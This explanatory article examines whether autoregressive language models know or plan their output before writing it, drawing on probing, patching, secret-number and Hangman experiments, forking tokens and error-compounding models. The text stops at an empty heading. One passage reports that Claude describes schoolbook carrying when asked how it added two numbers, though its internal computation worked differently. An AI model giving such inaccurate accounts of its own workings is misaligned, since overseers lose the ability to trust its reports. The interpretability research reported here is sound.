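# What a language model knows about its output before writing it, and whether this limits its planning

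## What does it mean to say that a model cannot know its output in advance?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by running such a network repeatedly, adding one small piece each time. From this, people often conclude that a language model cannot know what it will say until it has said it, and therefore cannot plan. "Know" can mean at least four things here, and whether the inability to plan follows depends on which one the speaker means.

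### How a model writes a line

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for". The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then uses a random number to pick a token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. If it picks "all", it adds "all" to the text and runs the model again, and now "the" has a probability of 0.77. Models that write left to right in this loop are called autoregressive.

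In an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's model Claude is given the first line of a couplet, *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*, and writes the second, *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. At the line break, the text does not yet contain the word "rabbit".

One run of the network over the text so far is a forward pass. The network turns each token into a vector of numbers and updates that vector through a stack of layers, from 12 in small older models to 96 or more in large ones. The vector at a given layer and token position is a hidden state. Inside each layer, one component works on every position separately, and another, attention, brings in information from elsewhere in the text. In simplified form, attention computes for position $i$

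$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ (the "value") is a vector computed from the hidden state at position $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on how well a "key" computed at $j$ matches a "query" computed at $i$.

The important part is $j \le i$, which means that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. In training, the whole text is already there, so the later positions have to be blocked out. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a mask that does this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. When the model is writing, there are no later positions to mask.

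So the hidden states at the line break cannot depend on "rabbit", but the hidden states at "starving" can depend on what the network computed at the line break. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the running hidden state as the only channel through which the network's components pass information across layers and positions. In practice, the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the network can use them at every later token, so it does not start afresh from the words alone. The earlier states depend only on the text, and rerunning the network would rebuild them exactly, but they hold the results of computation on that text, and those results may concern words to come.

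The network converts the final layer's hidden state at the last position into probabilities for the next token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) objects to the common phrase "predict the next best word" because the network produces a whole distribution, and choosing a word from it is a separate decision. The random draw happens after the forward pass ends, so the network provides only probabilities even for the next token, and it receives the chosen token as input to the following pass.

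### Writing with and without a written plan

End-to-end generation means writing a whole text in this way, from first token to last, with no separate plan, outline or draft. If $c$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole text is a product of the single steps:

$$P(y \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, c)$$

*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, contrasts this with plan-then-generate systems. These produce a plan $z$ from the prompt and then condition the text on it, so the probability of each token becomes $P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, z, c)$. For the couplet, $z$ might be a note to end on "rabbit" and write about hunger. The system in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) writes a plan of the whole book, then an early plan for the first chapter, then the chapter. Chain of thought also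 puts helpful text before the answer, in the form of written reasoning.

A written plan does not remove the puzzle, though. If the model writes its outline token by token, one can ask what it knew about the outline before the first word of that. (The term "end-to-end" also varies. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025) applies it to a model that writes a plan and a summary in a single pass, which under the definition above counts as writing with a plan.)

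### The claim as people make it

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a March 2024 interview that people plan an answer before producing it, while language models "just produce one word after the other instinctively" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The notes to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) still list planning among the things he thinks these models cannot do.

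Researchers have started from a similar assumption. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) called it a "natural hypothesis" that left-to-right generation leaves a model without any plan for the sentence as a whole. If so, machine text should lack the foresight of human text, and a detector could look for the difference. The paper tested a detector that compared the probability a model assigned to each word given only the preceding text with the probability it assigned given the text on both sides. The detector failed, and the paper took this as a hint of internal planning, though the evidence is weak because a detector can fail for many reasons. Anthropic's researchers guessed that Claude would write the second line of the carrot couplet word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. They set out to show this but found that Claude had planned the rhyme.

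*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the human advantage as that writers typically know their goals before the exact argument or phrasing. LeCun gives the example of a bilingual speaker whose thought is much the same whether it will come out in French or English. That speaker doesn't have the words yet either. On both accounts, people have a goal in advance, so not knowing its exact words would not by itself set a model apart from them.

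The argument that a model cannot know its output in advance because it writes one token at a time applies only to autoregressive models, which are the most common kind. DiffusionGemma instead fills in a block of text over repeated steps and can revise earlier positions based on later ones. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that it predicts the length of its response before it settles on the words.

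### Four things "know" can mean

Go back to the model at the end of the first line. "It knows how the second line will end" could mean any of these:

1. Information about the ending is present in the hidden states. Someone who could read them at the line break would predict "rabbit" better than chance.
2. The model uses that information. It writes "starving" partly because "rabbit" is in prospect.
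3. The model can report it in words. Asked for the last word before writing the line, it answers "rabbit", and "rabbit" is what it would have written.
4. The exact output is fixed. Only one second line can follow.

Presence is the least demanding of these. The network has just read "grab it", so its hidden states contain information about how those words sound, which alone narrows down the rhyme. Someone reading those states could predict the ending quite well even if the model did nothing to prepare it until the last word. A model can also contain information that does not reach its answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes models that encode the direction of cause and effect in their hidden states but do not express it in their yes-or-no answers.

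The information a model uses can also differ from what it reports. Anthropic found that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school. A later experiment, in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), shows the difference more clearly. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced an internal pattern tied to the word "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude now said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Evidently, some of the information that guided its writing was outside the pattern its answers relied on.

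A model that correctly predicts its own output has not necessarily used information about its own state. It might predict that its couplet will end in "rabbit" because "rabbit" is the obvious rhyme, as any reader of light verse might.

Whether the output is fixed in advance depends largely on how the program picks tokens. If it always picks the most probable one, the second line is determined once the first is written, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The network doesn't have to represent the second line at that point, just as the thousandth digit of pi was determined before anyone calculated it. If the program samples instead, the output also depends on random draws. *Heads or Tails* (2025) models the generated text as a deterministic function of the prompt and the random number at each step. Until those numbers are drawn, several second lines remain possible.

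*How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that a model's hidden state can contain information about an output that is not yet fixed. It predicted the length of a model's answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. On a counting-down task, where the prompt determines the length, the predictions for a Llama model were off by 5.27 tokens on average, compared with 150.18 for always guessing the median. The predictions also beat the median on ordinary-language questions, but by a smaller margin. The same question can produce answers of different lengths each time the model is sampled, which limits how precisely any method can predict the length from the prompt alone.

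### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers have three main tools for telling these cases apart. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a given fact, such as the coming rhyme, from hidden states. Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run, such as one on a couplet with a different rhyme, to see whether the output changes. Steering adds a direction to a hidden state, or strengthens or weakens a feature in it, to change the output in a chosen way. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) computes such a direction by averaging the hidden states after many lines with one rhyme sound and subtracting the average for another.

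A successful probe is evidence that a model's internal state contains some information, but it takes an intervention, such as patching or steering, to get evidence that the model uses it. Anthropic's researchers illustrate the difference with a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. They asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Before it answered, their reading of the internal state showed "Soccer", and Claude said soccer. At that point, the state could have been just a record of a choice made elsewhere. But when they swapped the "Soccer" pattern for "Rugby", Claude said rugby, and changing a mere record would not have changed the answer. Interventions can mislead too, since a forceful enough edit may push a network into behaviour that its undisturbed states would never cause. The best evidence therefore combines a reading from the normal run with an edit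 that has the expected effect.

### Planning under uncertainty

Planning a line requires some representation of how the line might end. Suppose the model picks "starving" because it leads to "rabbit". For that choice to depend on the ending, something inside the network at that moment must differ according to which ending the line is heading toward. A model with no such representation could still produce the same line by choosing each word to fit the ones before it and finding a rhyme only when it reached the end. We cannot always tell from the finished text which of these happened.

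A model can plan an ending that it isn't certain to write. Maar and colleagues divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model forms an early representation of a later goal word, and that representation helps cause the word to appear. In backward planning, the model uses the representation to choose the words in between. The researchers count planning as successful if those words make the goal word more likely. A model that favours "rabbit" at the line break may still sample words that lead elsewhere. If it samples "His hunger was a powerful", then "habit" becomes the better ending, and a model that had represented both rhymes can use it instead.

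LeCun's account of planning allows for uncertain outcomes. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he describes a system that imagines the result of a sequence of actions and checks it against an objective. He adds that the imagined result may be several possible states, because the world may not be completely deterministic. Sampling each token at random introduces a mild form of the same uncertainty. His objection to language models must therefore be that they lack these imagined outcomes, and whether that is true depends on what their hidden states contain and do.

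### Planning puzzles are a separate question

Much of the literature on whether language models can plan tests whether a model's answer solves a problem, rather than whether the model had formed any of that answer before writing it. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, a model gets one arrangement of blocks and must list the moves that turn it into another. *ALPINE* (2024) similarly defines planning as finding a path through a network from a source to a target. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites several such studies to support the view that next-token predictors are "ill-suited for planning tasks". The results of these studies apply to models from 2023 and 2024.

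One sceptical argument, which Maar and colleagues quote from Kambhampati and colleagues, seems to apply to both questions. According to this argument, a system that takes constant time over each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. The premise is sound enough, and *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) also notes that current models, unlike people, spend a fixed amount of processing on each token. A block puzzle can need a long search, so a fixed budget per token limits the model, at least until it writes out intermediate steps. Keeping track of a planned rhyme for eight words needs far less processing. Maar and colleagues point out that people, whose general planning is also limited, still plan ahead when they speak, and that fairly simple programs were already producing rhymed verse. A model could fail at block puzzles and still write toward "rabbit".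 It could also solve the puzzles by writing out one attempt after another, without knowing at the start how its text would end.

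## What does writing one token at a time leave unknown?

Writing one token at a time sounds like a restriction on what a model can write, but mathematically it isn't one. Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ be a complete text whose last token marks its end. The chain rule of probability gives

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This is the same product that described end-to-end generation, without the prompt. It holds for every probability distribution over texts, including the texts of a writer who always settles the last line first. To check this, take any distribution and write $P(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ for the total probability of all texts that begin with those tokens. The correct probability for the next token is then

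$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_t)}{P(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}$$

Multiplying these fractions from the first token to the last cancels each numerator with the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the whole text. *NeuroMAS* (2026) also counts the end marker as a token, so the rule covers a text's length as well as its wording.

A program that draws each token with the correct probability therefore produces every possible text exactly as often as a program that picks a whole text at once and then types it out. But the chain rule guarantees only that the correct probabilities exist. A network with a fixed amount of computation for each token may be unable to compute them, and training may fail to teach it how.

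Suppose a text reads "She works as", and the next noun is "accountant" with probability 0.6, "bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "clerk" with 0.1. Only "accountant" takes "an", so the correct probability is 0.6 for "an" and 0.4 for "a". If the program draws "a", the probability of "accountant" falls to 0, "bookkeeper" rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and "clerk" to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The chance of getting "a bookkeeper" is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, the same probability "bookkeeper" had at the start.

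So a correct prediction of the next token depends on words that come later. But the network could give "an" a probability of 0.6 without representing "accountant", because it might have learned only that "an" follows sentences like this one 60% of the time. Researchers have therefore looked inside Qwen-3 models for a representation of the noun.

### The draw happens outside the network

What the network lacks is the result of the draw, which comes only after the forward pass. Suppose a user wants a random number from 1 to 10, and the model gives "7" a probability of 0.4, more than any other number. If the user first asks which number it is going to pick, its best forecast is "7", and that forecast will be right 40% of the time. No method of forecasting can do better. If the model forecasts the number $k$ with probability $f_k$ and the program draws it with probability $p_k$, then, because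 the draw is independent of the forecast,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_k f_k\, p_k \le \max_k p_k = 0.4$$

The same limit applies to an outside observer who can read every number in the network, unless they know the random number in advance.

Uncertainty grows with the length of the text. If a text involves ten independent choices and the most likely option has a probability of 0.9 each time, the chance of predicting all ten correctly is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. For a hundred such choices, it is about 1 in 38,000.

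These figures are for exact wording. If each choice is between "big" and "large", a model could predict the meaning of its text with certainty and still have almost no chance of predicting the words. It could also give the exact probability that it will pick 7, say 40%, without being able to predict whether it will pick 7 this time.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token. In the example, it then picks 7 every time, so a forecast of 7 is always right. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that taking the top token doesn't add a decision inside the network, because the program applies a fixed rule to the network's scores.

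However, that rule can lead to a noun other than the most likely one. Suppose the illustrative probabilities were instead 0.4 for "accountant", 0.35 for "bookkeeper" and 0.25 for "clerk". "Accountant" would still be the most likely noun, but "a" would now be more likely than "an", by 0.6 to 0.4. The program would choose "a", and then "bookkeeper". To forecast this, a model would have to account for the selection rule and the order of the words, as well as the most likely noun.

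Many programs discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Shkolnikov measured the effect on yes-or-no questions whose true answer was in the prompt, using two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The discarding rule usually removed the false answer. It left that answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. Some sampled answers were false even when the model scored the true answer higher, so a single sampled answer can differ from the one the model's state favoured.

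### Has the model really picked a number?

The missing draw causes a problem in games where the model has to keep a secret. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, first made this argument with twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. They argued that a chatbot doesn't pick an object and stick to it, as a person does. It only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, so every object that fits those answers remains possible. They called this set of possibilities a superposition.

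They also proposed a test in which the player gives up, asks for the object, and then has the chatbot generate that last reply again. Sometimes the chatbot will name a different object that also fits all its answers, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom game based on this idea and compares it to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version" of twenty questions, in which there is no object at the start and the answers gradually determine one.

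Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, explain why the model has nowhere to store a secret number. The stored keys and values depend only on the text, and randomness enters the computation only through the tokens that the program emits. So if two conversations both consist of the same request to think of a number and the reply "Done", the model's state is the same in both, and it can't contain a 3 in one and an 8 in the other.

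Before a model answers, its internal state can hold a leaning produced by the prompt, but not a pick that differs between two runs with identical text. Anthropic's experiment with the silently chosen sport, in which researchers read "Soccer" from Claude's internal state before it answered, is consistent with this. The text of the prompt can produce a leaning toward soccer, and it will produce the same leaning every time.

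*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) suggests using probabilities to check whether a chatbot has made a choice. If it has chosen between rock, paper and scissors, nearly all the probability should be on one of them when the user asks. Shkolnikov ran a similar test with Gemma and Qwen. He showed them ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he then asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten options. In a second version, the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, and the models put about 99.9% of their probability on it. In a third, he let the program sample a choice and add it to the text, and the models stuck to it in about 99% of continuations. So these models don't have a choice until it is in the text, but they are good at keeping it after that.

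Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had instead concluded from the same behaviour that the model's hidden goal was drifting. They gave each model ten numbers or ten named things, told it to pick one secretly, and had another model ask yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which one the model had picked. In nearly every game, the answer changed at least once. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its answer on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with named things.

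Shkolnikov objects that each question only measures what the model favours after reading that question and everything before it, so nothing need have drifted. He saw similar changes when the text contained no secret, and almost none when it did. He seems right about this, but the earlier experiment also suggests that a preference the text fixes at one point may not last as more text is added. Luo and colleagues ran most of their models at temperature 0, so random sampling didn't cause the changes in those models. Their favourites changed because the conversation grew. When Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its probabilities close to those of the first turn, the share of turns with a change fell from 37% to 14%.

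Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a neat piece of arithmetic instead. Suppose a player has picked one number from 1 to 10 and answers honestly. Someone asks "Is it 1?" in one game, "Is it 2?" in another, and so on up to 10. The player's probabilities of saying yes must add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“Is it } i\text{?”}) = 1$$

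The researchers asked 17 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, each question 200 times. For many models the sum was 0 or close to it, because they said no to everything. Any single guess is probably wrong, so "no" is the safer answer if there is no number to check. Models said yes most often to 7.

One version of GPT-4o came close to passing, with a sum of 1.085, but this looks like luck. Its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised its rate of saying yes to 7 from about 60% to 90%, as a fixed bias toward 7 would.

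The same researchers also had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about properties such as its size and weight. It answered about 75 questions on average before contradicting itself, and only 13.5% of games reached the end without a contradiction. The researchers attributed this to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told the model the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, only 27.5% of games reached the end. Most games would apparently have included a contradiction even with a stable object, so this test is much weaker evidence than the sums.

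### A consistent player may still have no secret

A player can be perfectly consistent without having a secret, just as a model can contradict itself after being told one. Kocakir and Ugurdag make this precise for a game in which one player picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and the other guesses it. After each guess, the first player says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. There are $9 \cdot 9 \cdot 8 \cdot 7 \cdot 6 = 27{,}216$ possible numbers.

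A host could instead pick no number at the start. After each guess, this host chooses at random one of the numbers that still fit all the earlier answers, uses it to answer the guess, and then forgets it. The resulting games have exactly the same distribution as those of an honest host who picked a number at random before the first guess. By the chain rule, drawing each answer with the correct probability given the earlier ones is equivalent to drawing the whole game at once. In simulations, the guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host.

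Real chatbots fall well short of this. On 26 November 2026, the two researchers played five games against ChatGPT Voice. In each game it said it had picked a number, but within seven turns no number could fit all its answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the researchers guessed 73685, ChatGPT said that only two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games it named a number that contradicted most or all of its answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten. Five games with one product are a small sample, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. A host without a secret has to work out again on every turn which answers are still possible, and in this game that takes a lot of computation.

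*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a system cannot avoid the problem if its replies depend only on the visible conversation. Suppose two words still fit the game so far. Some guess will require a different reply for each word. The conversation is the same whichever word is the secret, so the system's reply probabilities are also the same, and they must be wrong for at least one of the words.

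The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same conversation. It doesn't apply to a system that always picks "planet", which could answer every guess correctly without storing anything. The limit is therefore on choosing a secret word freely rather than on having a definite one.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested this on four open-weight models. After four turns of Hangman, they copied the game several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked about five candidates, including the one it had revealed. The model passed if it answered yes to that word and no to the rest. Models passed in 2% to 12% of games when they had only the visible conversation, and in 82% to 98% when the system also kept their private written reasoning from turn to turn.

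In a guessing game with Google's Gemini 3, the reasoning summary recorded that Gemini had chosen "GALAXY". When the user asked on the next turn whether the word contained an A, the new summary gave the secret word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no A. Gemini had picked a word by writing it in tokens the user couldn't normally read, but it lost the word because the system didn't keep those tokens. Shanahan and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that a hidden monologue would solve the problem. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default and OpenAI lets developers do the same, so whether a chatbot can keep a secret word from one turn to the next now depends partly on the product.

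Huang and colleagues go further than the evidence from their three experiments when they conclude that language models are "reactive post-hoc solvers rather than proactive planners". A model can write toward a rhyme as long as the first line of the couplet makes it lean toward some ending and that leaning affects the words in between. The ending doesn't have to differ between identical runs, so a model that can't secretly settle on a random number might still be able to do this.

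### When one draw redirects the whole answer

Most sampled tokens make little difference to a text, but a few determine how it ends. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) called these forking tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* and developed a way to find them. They started with one answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At each token, they swapped in every alternative with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the answer 30 times from there. They counted how often each final answer appeared.

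One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Continuations from the first part of its reasoning most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who has the same birthday but was born in 1967. From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. If the model had written "Robin" instead, the final answers would have been completely different. Sometimes the deciding token was less obvious, as in a maths problem where the answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

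The frequency of forks varied by task. The researchers found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, 43% of answers to general knowledge questions and 27% of answers to school maths problems. The figure was 7% for short stories that had to finish with one of two given endings, and zero for a simple coin-flip puzzle.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that language models may differ from people at forks, where a single word can change the rest of the text. Someone who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but accidentally says "hole", is unlikely to go on to tell a story about a hole, but a language model might. The researchers take this as a sign that people have some plan before they speak, while models decide as they go.

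A fork doesn't rule out a plan, although that is a reasonable reading of the bracket. Before token 34, GPT-3.5 might have represented both actresses and been ready to continue with either, in which case the draw determined which of two prepared answers it gave. The researchers acknowledge that a model could be considering two outcomes, each tied to a different wording. A fork does show that the outcome was still open just before it, so nobody could have forecast it reliably from the model's state. An outcome that never changes doesn't prove there was a plan either, because any competent attempt at an easy sum will end in the same number, however little of it the model worked out in advance.

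A later study, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), makes generation look less chaotic. It repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, using 200 continuations for each alternative token, and 1,000 for a couple of questions. With only a few continuations, each final answer's share jumps around from one token to the next, mostly because of sampling noise. With hundreds, the shares stay level or drift slowly, apart from sharp changes at a small number of forks.

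For long stretches, the words the program draws hardly change how likely each final answer is. But the evidence comes from small models choosing among a few fixed answers, and a story can go wrong or change direction in many more ways.

(The term has a second meaning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) applies it to tokens where the model's probability is spread over many options, whether or not the choice affects the answer. It found that the most uncertain 20% of tokens accounted for most of the gains when Qwen3 models were trained with rewards for correct reasoning. Some of those tokens could be choices between synonyms, which would not count as forks in the other sense.)

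### Do errors pile up?

If one bad draw can ruin an answer, long answers would seem to be in trouble. Yann LeCun has made this argument informally since 2023, and *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) repeats his description of language models as "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers. If the errors are independent and the text can never get back, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is still acceptable at the end is

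$$P(\text{acceptable}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an output contains no errors is about 37% for 100 tokens (the example in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, 2025), about 13% for 200, and about two in a billion for 2,000. LeCun, who has argued from this calculation, called independence a very strong assumption in his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman.

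The chain rule shows that writing one token at a time doesn't force $e$ to be above zero. A model with exactly the right probabilities for a collection of error-free texts could sample forever without making an error. Errors come from the network's imperfect probabilities, and a system that chose whole texts at once with imperfect probabilities would make them too.

The formula also holds only if errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) similarly claims that a model cannot roll back an early mistake. In ordinary generation, a model can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes such corrections as routine. They are usually good enough for a wrong step in a calculation, where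 only the final answer matters, but may not be for a wrong fact in the middle of a finished essay.

The chance of finishing without any errors depends only on the error rate while everything so far is right. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that the formula is, if anything, too optimistic, because errors aren't independent and one makes the next more likely. This is a mistake, because what happens after the first error doesn't affect the chance of making none.

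If the 1% error rate is an average over all tokens, clustering makes a flawless answer more likely. Suppose errors in a 200-token answer come only in blocks of 20 tokens, and each block independently has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong. The average error rate per token is still 1%, but the chance of a flawless answer is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, compared with 13% if each token's errors were independent.

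One error leads to others by making recovery harder. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough model in which the failure rate at step $t$ grows as $\bar{q}(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar{q}$ is the rate when all the earlier steps are right and $c$ is the effect of earlier errors. The paper doesn't estimate $c$ from data, so the model describes how errors could compound without measuring how much they do.

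*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* has some evidence that a model's early mistakes make later ones more likely. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied, so mistakes in the earlier digits shouldn't affect it. Yet the models often got it wrong when they wrote out the whole product themselves, and did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that a model may detect that its output so far is wrong and keep making mistakes. An older paper, *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), also suggests that errors compound. It found that the probabilities two GPT-2 models gave to long sentences were further from the true ones than adding up the average error per token would predict.

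The main alternative to LeCun's formula, in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separates a small number of key tokens from the rest. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key tokens with error rate $e_{\text{key}}$, and the others have a much lower rate $e_{\text{non}}$, the chance of no errors becomes

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

The odds of an error-free answer improve if the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the answer's length, $n$. Dividing the errors unevenly isn't enough, because when errors are independent, the odds depend almost entirely on their expected total. Suppose key tokens have an error rate of 2% and the others never go wrong. If an answer grows from 200 tokens to 2,000 but its key tokens only increase from 10 to 20, the chance of no errors falls from 82% to 67%, rather than to two in a billion. *Forking Fast* found that forks are rare, which supports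 the idea of a few key tokens, but it didn't test how their number grows with length.

A 1% rate of permanent errors also can't explain some results. In the third experiment by Huang and colleagues, models had to perform a number trick in which the last remaining number always matches one set aside earlier. DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning before it answers, got it right in all 150 attempts. Even if its reasoning had been only 200 tokens long, it would have succeeded about 20 times at a 1% rate. Its rate of permanent errors must have been far lower, either because it made few errors or because it caught them.

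The formula limits a model's ability to forecast its output more than its ability to answer correctly. To forecast its exact output, a model has to predict every token correctly. But many different texts can contain the correct answer, and the model only has to write one of them. At the start of a long solution, a model could therefore have almost no chance of predicting its exact next hundred words and still be nearly certain to reach the right result.

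## What can be read from a model's internal state about text it has not yet written?

A model's hidden states can contain information about the likely answer, its length or the next few words, but not the result of a random draw that hasn't happened yet. Researchers have looked for all three kinds of information, mostly by training probes.

A successful probe is hard to interpret because, when there is no random sampling, anyone with a copy of the model could work out its whole output from the prompt by running it. A probe is therefore useful for showing how much of the output a simple method can read from the state without redoing the model's work.

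### A few words ahead

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tried to recover several coming tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". It uses the hidden state at "in" to predict "New", and the researchers tested whether "York" could also be recovered from that state.

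Their simplest method was a linear map from the state to the later token. They also ran the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and replaced the hidden state at its last token with the one from "in". If the model then wrote "New York City", the transplanted state must have carried that information, because the new prompt had nothing to do with the arena. The transplant worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors optimised to make the model produce the later tokens.

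With those vectors, the method predicted later tokens with more than 48% accuracy at its best layers. A table of which token usually follows each token was 20.1% accurate for the token after next. The method's accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas information about the next token was clearest in the last layer. Accuracy also rose with GPT-J's confidence. The method correctly predicted the token after next 95% of the time when GPT-J gave its next token a probability above 90%, and 26% of the time when that probability was below 30%.

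These figures probably overstate how well a single state predicts later tokens, for two reasons. The researchers tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are presumably easier than average. They also gave the transplanted run the tokens in between, so to predict "York" it had the word "New" as well as the state from "in". The table also had "New", so the state clearly added something, but the rest of GPT-J still ran after the transplant and may have helped produce "York". The linear maps, which had neither the extra word nor the extra computation, were right only about a quarter of the time.

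### Length and number of steps

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether properties of a whole response can be predicted from a model's hidden states before it starts writing. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2), each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a chat version, trained further to follow instructions. They recorded the hidden states at the end of a prompt and let the model answer, always taking the most probable token. Then they trained small neural networks to predict properties of the answer from the recorded states.

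The scores for response length and the number of steps in a maths solution measure how well the predicted ranking matched the real one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table gives the range across the four models, first on new prompts from the dataset used for training and then on a different dataset.

| Property and version | Same dataset | Different dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
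| Length, chat | 0.80–0.85 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Length, base | 0.41–0.64 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Steps, chat | 0.67–0.82 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Steps, base | 0.63–0.84 | 0.50–0.66 |

The paper concludes that models need instruction training to represent such properties well. That fits the results for length, but the base models did about as well as the chat models on steps.

The probes did worse on a different dataset, which suggests that they relied partly on peculiarities of the prompts they were trained on. The data also included responses cut off partway through, with the labels recomputed, so some of these predictions may have been made after the model had started writing.

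A bigger problem is that a maths teacher could guess roughly how many steps a solution will take just from reading the question. To show that a model's state contains more than the difficulty of the question, a probe would have to predict more accurately than a program given only the prompt. For categorical properties, Dong and colleagues used random guessing as their baseline, which is much easier to beat.

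They also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The chat models did far worse than the probes, and the base models' estimates were close to useless. The comparison is a little unfair because the probes had been trained on recorded lengths for that task. Still, it shows that a model can be unable to report information that is easy to read from its state.

### The answer before the reasoning

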